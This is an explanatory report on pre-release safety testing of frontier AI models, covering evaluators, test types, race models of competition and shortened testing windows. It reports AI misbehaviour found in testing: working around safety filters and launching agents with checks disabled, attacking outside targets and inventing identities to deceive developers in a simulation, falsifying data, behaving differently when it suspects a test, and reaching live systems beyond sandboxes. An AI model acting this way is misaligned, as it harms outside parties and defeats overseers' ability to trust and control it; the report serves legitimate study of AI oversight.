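# Safety testing of AI models before release: commercial pressure, realistic test environments and the exposure of organisations

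## What is tested before an AI model is released, and by whom

Before an AI company releases a new model, it runs tests to learn what the model can do, how it tends to behave and whether its safeguards work. This is usually called pre-deployment testing. The results help the company decide how closely to guard the model's files, whether employees may use it, which requests to block for the public, and whether to release it at all. Outside organisations also do some of the testing, nearly always with the company's permission.

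Companies began to publish policies on severe risks in September 2023, and sixteen of them promised to do so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that itself tests models, compares the twelve policies published by December 2025. Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability (such as helping a novice make a biological weapon) at which the company commits to add protections. The same number contain conditions for holding back a release.

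### From training to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good example because the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes most of the steps in testing it before release. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model, published at release.

OpenAI trained Astra on a large body of data and then by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. During training, a developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which testers can examine long before the product is finished. Early results matter because OpenAI's risk policy, the Preparedness Framework, requires safeguards before release for a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous field, and during development for one that reaches "Critical". When OpenAI came to think that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity,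 it encrypted the checkpoints, tightened access to them and paused any internal work with the model that did not meet the new rules.

The next stage was internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it. OpenAI's staff wanted to use Astra as a coding agent (an agent is a model that works through many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line). The company first ran tests of Astra's behaviour that could block internal use, then restricted that use for an initial period.

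Internal use also serves as a test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 includes findings from monitoring how the company's own staff worked with the model. Anthropic found the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very occasionally launching helper agents with the checks disabled. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, so a prepared test of a few hundred runs would probably miss it.

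Evaluators outside the developer tend to get access to a model late in its development. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, received a version of Astra that OpenAI describes as near-final. Anthropic gives outside testers several versions of a model and uses their findings as one input to its launch decision.

The company itself decides whether to release a model. For Astra, OpenAI compiled an internal report on safeguards, the Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided. OpenAI classed the model as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. It then released Astra with its strongest safeguards so far and limited the most sensitive cyber and biology abilities to vetted users.

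It is debatable how strictly test scores determine such a decision. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) asked how much higher a later Anthropic model would have had to score on its biological tests to trigger the next threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by intuition, though mostly with good results.

Testing continues after release. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, lists later occasions for it: when a developer connects the model to web search or other software, or when outsiders build new agent software that improves the same model's performance.

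### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do when it tries. Irregular, a security company, gave Astra 226 challenges from its FrontierCyber suite, in which a model must find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them, while OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Some of the successful attacks used previously unknown flaws in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The score is evidence of how much Astra could help an attacker, but not of whether it would attack anything without being asked.

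To learn how a model will behave, testers need to watch what it does when it has a choice. AISI built a simulation in which Astra had to solve a difficult cybersecurity exercise, earlier attempts had failed, and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Other language models simulated every tool and website, so Astra could not reach any real system. In 60 of 499 runs, it left the exercise and took malicious actions against outside targets. For instance, it wrote harmful code as a contribution to an open-source project and invented identities to deceive the project's developers. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out the internet more explicitly, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. A behaviour test therefore measures a rate in one particular setting, and a sentence in the instructions can change that rate by a factor of thirty.

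Safeguard tests check whether a model's protections work. These protections are the model's training to refuse and classifiers, which are separate programs that monitor a conversation and block dangerous content. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risk, tested a protected version of Astra. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tighter protection also affected legitimate users, as Astra allowed 95.3% of harmless requests, down from 99%.

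In other safeguard tests, people try to get past a model's protections. OpenAI hired four private organisations to look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse, and let them see which layer of protection had blocked each attempt. None of them found a jailbreak that met the company's criteria for severity. That is a good result for one testing period, but it does not prove that no such jailbreak exists. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records vulnerabilities in every system the institute had tested. It also reports that, of two models released six months apart, one took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other. Safeguard tests perhaps measure how much effort an attack takes more than whether it is possible.

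### Why capability testers switch the filters off

A model that declines to answer a question scores the same as a model that doesn't know the answer. For example, one of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory knowledge, and OpenAI uses an expert score of 80% as its warning line. Astra scored 63.33%, but it had refused or only partly answered many of the questions. When OpenAI counted all of those as correct, the score rose to 90%, which is above the warning line.

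Counting a model's refusals as successes in a capability test gives only an upper bound on what it can do, so it is better to remove the safeguards that cause the refusals. Developers therefore keep a "helpful-only" version of a model without safeguards, and SecureBio ran its capability tests of Astra with OpenAI's classifiers off. According to Eastern Eye, AISI's researchers also remove many of the restrictions in public versions to see what a system might do in the wrong hands.

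Testers who have access only to the public version of a model may be unable to evaluate it fully. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes how several independent organisations failed to get a full evaluation of Claude Fable 5, the publicly available version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The system refused some of their test prompts or passed them to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. On one benchmark, ProgramBench, the rate of such fallbacks was 100%. Scores obtained under those conditions are a poor measure of Fable 5's performance.

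A capability score is a lower bound, even with the filters off. Testers can put only limited effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. OpenAI notes that better prompts, longer runs, further training or different software around the model could bring out more than its testers saw.

Safeguard tests, by contrast, must be run with the filters on, and with the same filters the public will get. OpenAI said it had fixed a problem in the safeguards of GPT-5.5, an earlier model, and that its own external testing campaigns had confirmed the fix. But Transformer reported in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that AISI could not properly test the final configuration, so the public had to rely on OpenAI's statement.

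Switching off a model's filters for hacking tasks creates a risk that it will get into outside systems, so it needs a sandbox, an isolated computing space that keeps it away from them. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models got into other organisations' live systems in 2026.

### Who does the testing

Most testing happens inside the company that develops the model. Anthropic says this was true of its September 2026 models. Outsiders would find it hard to match the resources involved. One portion of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks in Astra took an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips, not counting the computing used to run the attacking models. In-house testers also had access to Astra's written reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards.

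Public institutes, of which AISI is the best known, bring expertise in national security. AISI is not a regulator. According to techUK (2024), it has from its early days offered its tests as early warnings and left the release decision to the developer. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the federal standards agency. CAISI has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024, which it later renegotiated to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. It added Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The agreements provide for government tests before public release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

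Private evaluators mostly specialise. Irregular tests hacking ability, SecureBio tests biology and Apollo tests for deception, while METR has examined how far Anthropic's models could automate AI research. The field is small, with a few dozen organisations worldwide by one estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Several evaluators can test the same model before its release. AISI, METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its launch in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

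Outside testing is mainly voluntary. NPR found that no law requires a developer to submit a model to outside testers. The European Union's AI Act recommends that large developers use them, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a risk framework and follow it. In 2026 the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Anthropic has also invited one firm to place evaluators inside the company. The developer still chooses who gets access, to which version and for how long, and outside testers often have only days.

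The public learns the results largely from the system card. Anthropic's card of September 2026 runs to more than 200 pages and covers severe risks, cybersecurity, everyday safeguards, the safety of agents, alignment (roughly, whether the model acts as its makers intend), the model's own possible welfare, and general capabilities. No common standard governs what goes into such reports, and evaluators told NPR that they can give little detail on how a developer reached a result. OpenAI's section on severe-risk safeguards summarises an internal report, and the company withholds some details because attackers could use them. Cards can also contain errors. Nineteen days after Astra's release, OpenAI revised the model's scores on a set of health tests because it had set the tests up incorrectly. Some evaluators, including Irregular, publish their own accounts, which readers can compare with the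 developer's.

### False negatives and false positives

A test can miss a real danger (a false negative) or raise an alarm about one that does not exist (a false positive). It is often hard to tell whether a test of a new model has made either error, and two of the tests of Astra show why.

In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning effort the testers requested, Astra's written reasoning included remarks about being tested. A model with this evaluation awareness may behave better in the test than it would outside. Apollo, which had three days for testing, concluded that the low rates, which could be false negatives, were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

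AISI's test, which recorded 60 attacks in 499 runs, may instead overstate the danger if Astra attacks only when it has correctly worked out that nothing is real. Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and it sometimes spotted actual mistakes in the simulation. AISI did not dismiss the result on that ground, because in earlier incidents other developers' models had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated and then gone beyond their limits.

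Capability tests can also overstate a model's abilities. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known browser-engine flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspects that memorisation inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

When a safety classifier blocks harmless work, engineers call it a false positive. Anthropic knowingly accepted false positives in Fable 5.1 in exchange for a wider margin of safety. Two months later, it had cut the number of blocks by about 55% in early testing of Fable 5.2, according to Help Net Security. Anthropic said the protection was as strong as before.

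A false positive affects the developer, which loses time, and its customers, who have some requests refused. With a false negative, the problem is released with the model and may harm organisations that had no say in the release. This report covers how much testing developers do when competitors are close behind, how realistic the test environment is (the files, tools, networks and simulated people that the model meets during a test), and what happens to everyone else when the testing is poor or a test affects systems outside its environment.

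## How competition changes a developer's choice of how much to test

A developer that spends two more weeks testing a model usually releases it two weeks later. If a competitor is about to launch something similar, it may lose customers or its lead in that time. This risk can affect the developer's choice of testing window, the time between testers getting a model and the decision to release it. There is little data on how companies make that choice, so much of the thinking comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game-theory models of the AI race treat "safety" as a single quantity, and testing is only part of it.

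### Teams that trade safety for speed

In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagine n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

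A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster, and at e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins. When µ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety level by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning rather than losing is worth the safety level times e, so the gain is ε × safety × e/µ. The cost is that the team wins 1/n of the time anyway, and its AI is now more likely to fail in those cases, which comes to ε/n. Teams stop cutting where gain and cost are equal:

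safety = µ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller.

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. With µ = 1 and enmity e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk rises to 80%. If there are two teams and enmity is halved to e = 0.5, the risk falls to zero.

In this model, more knowledge about capabilities increases the risk. If the two teams know their own capabilities, or everyone's, the risk at µ = 1 and e = 1 rises from 50% to 67%. When all capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. A leader with a rival just behind it therefore takes almost no precautions. More teams do not always increase the risk. When teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones take large risks, and if µ is high,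 a weak team seldom wins a crowded race.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), a later extension of the original model, points out that a disaster in that model sets every team's payoff to zero. That assumption may suit a global catastrophe, but when a badly tested product fails, the company that released it usually suffers more than its competitors do.

### A race in rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which the risk from unsafe choices falls on the player who makes them. The race takes W rounds of work, and in each round a player chooses SAFE or UNSAFE. SAFE costs c and moves the player at speed 1. UNSAFE costs nothing and moves the player at a higher speed, s, so a player who always chooses UNSAFE finishes in W/s rounds. Each round brings a small benefit, b, and the first to finish gets a large prize, B, which players share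 if they tie. A player who always chooses UNSAFE loses everything with probability p, and one who chooses it half the time runs half that risk.

Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, write out the average payoffs per round. If the prize is large enough, b and c hardly matter and can drop out. In units of B/W, a player then earns:

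| | Rival plays SAFE | Rival plays UNSAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays SAFE | 1/2 | 0 |
| Player plays UNSAFE | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two SAFE players tie and split the prize. When a SAFE player faces an UNSAFE one, the UNSAFE player wins the whole prize in fewer rounds (hence the s) unless a disaster occurs (hence the 1 − p). Two UNSAFE players also tie, but they finish sooner and risk a disaster.

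Two players do better if both play SAFE than if both play UNSAFE when 1/2 > (1 − p)s/2, which means p > 1 − 1/s. But they may still play UNSAFE when this condition holds. Han and colleagues assume that players in a population tend to copy whoever is doing better. Copying favours SAFE if SAFE earns more on average against a rival who is equally likely to play either way. Comparing the row totals gives the condition 1/2 > 3(1 − p)s/2, or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

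Between the two thresholds, unsafe play spreads even though everyone would gain from safety. If UNSAFE is one and a half times as fast as SAFE (s = 1.5), the thresholds are risks of about 33% and 78%. Above 78%, players become safe without regulation. Below 33%, they are jointly better off taking the risk, so a rule forcing them to be safe would lower their earnings.

These results hold when the prize is near. When it is very far off, the income from each round matters more and safe players mostly take over. Who competes with whom also matters. In simulations by Cimpeanu and colleagues, unsafe play became rarer when a few players had many more connections than the rest, but evenly connected networks made little difference. A market with a handful of leading developers who all watch each other is probably closer to an evenly connected network.

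### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, turned this race into an online game. They recruited 471 people and analysed the choices of 338, in 172 pairs. Each person played a company and chose SAFE (one step forward) or UNSAFE (1.5 steps) in every round. UNSAFE also earned more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and after each later round.

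Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. The winner could then lose everything, and the more often they had chosen UNSAFE, the more likely this was. For a winner who had always chosen UNSAFE, the probability was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. From the second round on, people chose UNSAFE 55.8% of the time in the 60% group and 56.4% in the 90% group. The standardised difference (Cohen's d) was 0.03, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small. People's appetite for risk in a separate gamble did not predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose UNSAFE 64% of the time (d = 0.34 and 0.32 compared with the other two groups). The similarity between the 60% and 90% groups fits poorly with the theory, since they lie on opposite sides of the 78% threshold, although the short game is not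 an exact copy of the model.

The rival's last move was the best predictor of whether a player chose UNSAFE. In the simpler analysis, the odds of choosing UNSAFE were about 2.4 times as high after the rival played UNSAFE as after the rival played SAFE.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen SAFE, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing UNSAFE by about a third. This result is barely significant by the usual statistical test, and it isn't significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen UNSAFE, the effect was in the opposite direction. These analyses were exploratory. Every group also had a rival, so the experiment can't show how people would have behaved without competition. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up with language models as players, reports that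 the models' policies were more extreme than people's.

### Where the hurry comes from

A developer may hurry because it wants its money sooner, because others share the danger it creates, or to beat its rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each motive contributes. In its model, three labs divide their computing power between customers, safety research and research to make their models more capable. The race runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human experts in every field.

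Gan works out how much danger a month's delay must remove before a lab will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, the monthly rates of catastrophe added up. For a racing lab, the answer is 8.3 percentage points, made up of three parts:

- **Discounting, 0.25 points.** Income that arrives later is worth less.
- **Shared hazard, 0.50 points.** A catastrophe would wipe out all three labs, but each lab counts only its own third of the loss that its speed threatens.
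- **The contest, 7.5 points.** Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning the commercial prize. A year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by 2.5.

If one rule set the pace for all three labs, discounting would be the only remaining reason to hurry, because one of them would get the prize however long the race took. The race would then take 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. If only one lab adopted the slow pace, its rivals would cut the share of computing they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall only to 57%. An agreement that covers audits but doesn't limit speed, such as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, doesn't remove the reward for arriving first.

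These figures illustrate a scenario and are not measurements. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then sets the strength of competition at whatever level makes that choice rational. The 7.5 points are therefore a remainder, covering whatever the other motives do not explain about the assumed speed.

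With a starting risk of 25%, the total falls from 8.3 points to 1.7. The contest then accounts for 44% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule, compared with 65% before. These shares are averages of the two orders in which the forces can be removed, because the order affects the result. So the claim that rivalry is the main cause of haste depends on how dangerous one thinks the race is.

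### When rivals can hold back

In Gan's model, labs choose a pace once and keep to it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises steadily but more slowly than the firms can advance. A disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible only when the leading firm is above the threshold.

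The outcome depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster would strike if both firms raced. When the hazard is low, the firms race, and no lasting restraint is stable. When it is high, a firm gains by slowing down briefly even if its rival never does, so permanent racing is not stable. At intermediate levels, racing and restraint are both stable, and each firm's best choice depends on how it expects the other to respond.

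The boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, where g is the speed of safety progress relative to the firms' top speed, α is how fast a firm's profit grows with its own progress, and β is how fast that profit shrinks with its rival's progress. With g = 1/2, α = 2 and β = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an intermediate case, with a hazard of 0.9. If a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it keeps racing too. The difference is only about 1.5%, but it is enough to make the leader race unless it expects the rival to slow down as well.

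Secrecy makes restraint harder. If a firm can see its rival's models only after a delay, a rival that cheats can build a larger lead before the firm reacts. In much of the middle range, restraint therefore survives only if the delay is short. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, knowledge increases the danger, because teams choose only once and can use what they know about their rivals only to judge how much safety they can give up. Firms that compete repeatedly can also use this knowledge to catch cheats. Developers release one model after another, so the repeated game is the better guide to testing.

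### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* called this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. If testing works the same way, a developer gains by cutting its tests even when it is certain its rivals will test in full.

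Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject this description of the race to artificial general intelligence, AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. They start from the payoffs that supporters of racing seem to assume: 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both do, and 4 for a lone racer, whose rival gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. They then make three changes:

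1. A race raises the risk of war, misuse and loss of control, so the payoff when both race falls from 2 to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma.
2. The winner may not gain lasting dominance, since rivals could steal its model, sabotage it or catch up. The lone racer's payoff falls from 4 to 3, and racing no longer beats restraint against a restrained rival.
3. Cooperation brings benefits of its own, so the payoff when neither races rises from 3 to 5.

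The result is a stag hunt, a game in which each side does best to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same, and to race if it expects the other to race.

The disagreement comes down to whether a lone racer does better than a player in a pair that holds back. The same comparison is possible in the race of rounds, where a lone UNSAFE player earns (1 − p)s and each of two SAFE players earns 1/2. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only while p is above 1 − 1/s and below 1 − 1/(2s). With s = 1.5, that means between 33% and 67%:

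| Risk p | Both SAFE | UNSAFE against SAFE | Both UNSAFE | Type of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.375 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.225 | Stag hunt, in which unsafe play spreads |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 | Stag hunt, in which safe play spreads |

Players may drift into choosing UNSAFE even in a stag hunt, because a player who chooses SAFE gets nothing if the rival chooses UNSAFE.

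Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write mainly about states, and their second change has less force for a company deciding how long to test a model. The company wants an earlier launch, which is a smaller but much more certain gain than world dominance. The danger from one shortened test is also far smaller than the danger from a war. Since both the gain and the danger are smaller, the argument doesn't establish which is larger.

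Their warning that racing in expectation of a race can start one applies better to companies. It fits the strongest result of the laboratory game, in which players answered unsafe moves with unsafe moves. The remedy depends on which game developers are in. In a stag hunt, showing developers that their rivals really do test may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, something must also make cutting tests less profitable, such as a penalty or the threat that others will retaliate at the next release.

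### Customers and liability

Businesses want AI products that work, and courts can make a seller pay for damage. Perhaps the market already rewards careful testing.

The race of rounds includes customers in a simple form. In each round there is some chance that they find out about an UNSAFE player's conduct and refuse its product, so that it earns nothing in that round. The following figures use Cimpeanu and colleagues' values (b = 4 and c = 1) with s = 1.5, and leave out both the final prize and the risk of disaster. If customers never find out, SAFE earns an average of 0.8 per round against an even mix of rivals, and UNSAFE earns 2.2. If they find out half the time, SAFE earns 1.4 and UNSAFE 1.35, so customers can make SAFE the more profitable choice even without the risk of disaster.

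A large prize cancels this effect. With B = 10,000 and W = 100, the prize is worth 150 per round to a lone UNSAFE player who avoids disaster, while wary customers can reduce that player's payoff by at most 2.4 per round. Customers therefore have more influence on a developer that depends on current sales than on one that expects to dominate the market later. Their influence also depends on what they can find out. They can see that a product has failed, but may know little about how long the developer tested it.

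One variant of Gan's model can stand in for liability. Each lab counts all the danger that its own research creates for the three labs, roughly as if it had to compensate the other two in full. The risk of catastrophe then falls from 75% to 33%, still well above the 6% under a common rule. Fudenberg and Koh likewise note that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms bore some of society's losses. Real liability is weaker than full compensation because a company can't pay out more than it owns and victims may struggle to prove what caused the damage.

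### From the models to a testing window

The basic trade-off fits well if testing delays the release, but the speeds in the models are too high. Suppose a developer releases a model every 26 weeks and spends two of those weeks on testing that delays the release. Skipping the tests would make it 26/24 times as fast, so s is about 1.08 rather than 1.5. The range in which everyone would gain from safety but unsafe play spreads then runs from 8% to 69%. It remains wide because the first developer to finish takes the whole prize, even if it finishes only a day ahead.

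This winner-takes-all assumption poorly fits a market in which several developers sell similar models and customers can switch. Gan's contest gives a lead less weight. At its fitted strength, a two-week lead would raise the chance of winning for one of three equal labs from 33.3% to about 34.2%. On this view, a developer gains very little by shortening a single testing window, though the gains from doing so repeatedly could add up.

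The lower threshold also needs careful interpretation, because the model counts only the developers' own earnings. For most releases, the chance that skipping two weeks of tests would ruin the developer is probably well below 8%, and the model then implies that developers are jointly better off skipping them. The models of Gan and of Fudenberg and Koh also leave out losses to anyone else, such as a hospital or a bank that uses the product. If a failure mainly harms outsiders, developers may all agree on a testing window that is too short for everyone else, and better cooperation between them would not lengthen it.

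Players in the laboratory also saw each other's choices after every round, whereas a developer sees its rivals' launch dates and, later, whatever their system cards disclose about testing. It may wrongly believe that they have cut their tests, and act on that belief.

In the models, safety is also something a developer buys, and each extra unit makes disaster less likely. But a test provides information, which reduces risk only if the test finds a problem and the developer acts on it. Even a developer that cares only about profit will do some testing, because a serious fault would embarrass it at launch and good results help to sell the product. Competition is more likely to shorten the later part of the testing window, when the developer has found the obvious faults and further testing mostly protects other people.

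## What has happened to testing time

If the race models describe developers accurately, testing time should have shrunk as more companies released competing products. There is evidence that it has, mostly from anonymous testers and from dates in evaluators' reports. The record has large gaps because developers do not always publish how long testers had.

### The 2025 report on OpenAI

The claim that OpenAI had cut its testing time became widely known through the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025), published on 11 April. Its sources were eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside. They said they had "just days" for evaluations that normally took several months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and they found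 concerning capabilities only after two months, much longer than a test of a few days would have run.

The immediate complaint was that some testers had less than a week to test o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, OpenAI was trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. TechBriefly also names the Chinese company DeepSeek. Testers also complained that OpenAI sometimes evaluated a less advanced version of a model than the one it released, which more testing time alone would not fix.

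Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are."

The accounts of eight people with direct experience are good evidence that OpenAI rushed some tests, but weaker evidence of a long-term trend, because the comparison depends on a single earlier model, GPT-4. GPT-4 was a large step beyond its predecessor, while o3 was the full version of o3-mini, which was already in use. OpenAI judged that o3 and the smaller o4-mini were below its High level in all three of the dangerous fields it tracks. Because that judgement depended on tests from the same hurried period, it may not justify a shorter test.

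### Testing windows in the published record

Evaluators' reports give firmer figures for a few models. METR received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release in February 2025. Two months later it tested o3 and o4-mini in "a relatively short time", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR used only simple scaffolds (the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory) and expected that more effort would have produced higher scores. It gave a day-by-day account of its work on the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) described its access but not the length of the test. The remaining entries come from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra.

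| Model | Tester | Time | Access | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week before release | An earlier checkpoint | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | "Relatively short", no number of days | Not described | TechCrunch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Two checkpoints, with visible reasoning | METR |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | No figure | Final checkpoint, a version without guardrails, and raw reasoning | METR |
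| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | Three days | Near-final version, with visible reasoning for two days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | "Limited", no number of days | Summaries of the model's reasoning often missing in long cyber tasks | OpenAI |

These windows range from three days to two weeks, and they do not get steadily shorter. METR had more time in November 2025 than in February. Apollo's three days in 2026 are not directly comparable with either, because Apollo was looking for deception, while METR was measuring ability at software tasks. If testing time fell from months to days, most of the fall probably happened by early 2025.

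Even the two-week window did not give METR two full weeks to test the final version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR received a first checkpoint on 4 November and a second on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was the final version. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that version and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November and published on 19 November. Except for results that clearly concern the early checkpoint, everything in the report dates from after the bug warning, so METR had at most a week to collect it.

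Testing windows are also short at Irregular, whose *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts its typical turnaround at about 48 to 72 hours. Before a release, the company usually runs at least thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one older model for comparison. Because Irregular is describing its own normal practice, this is better evidence of what is usual than a complaint about one launch.

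### Testers' accounts from July 2026

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers said they had far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. The people who spoke to the Financial Times had compared days with months. Both groups may be right, but their accounts together do not show one continuous decline.

Limits on access also reduce how much testing outside researchers can do in the days they have. They often share a single endpoint, the online connection they use to send requests to a model. The developer limits how many requests it accepts, so one group's large test can use up capacity another group needs. Axios found that researchers quickly reached these limits and could not finish large evaluations before release.

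Good tests are becoming more expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark that would require models to exploit serious, unpublished flaws. Canal said EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid.

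Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, thinks that testing windows are short, access is limited and benchmarks are expensive because outside testing is voluntary. Testers have to stay on good terms with the companies that give them access. This is compatible with the explanation about competition. Rivalry may give a developer a reason to offer three days, and the tester has to accept them because the developer controls access.

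Staff inside the companies also work under time pressure. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of Anthropic's system card for that model, cites the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who points out that Anthropic used the model to debug the software for testing it because time was short. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the system meant to measure it.

### Changes to written commitments

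OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, the same month as the Financial Times report. The new version lets the company adjust its safeguard requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the new version also no longer treats mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

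The clause about other developers is direct evidence that OpenAI considers its rivals' conduct when it decides how much protection to require. But the clause covers safeguards and does not set a number of days for testing. It also only gives permission, so it does not show that OpenAI has ever weakened anything because of a rival.

Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026 and dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Pausing hurts a company most when its rivals carry on, so competition is a plausible motive. But a promise to stop developing a dangerous model is different from a promise to test every model for a certain time, and a company could drop its promise to pause while testing for longer.

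By July 2026, companies across the industry were retreating from their safety commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators for its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that the reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or removed earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger levels. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

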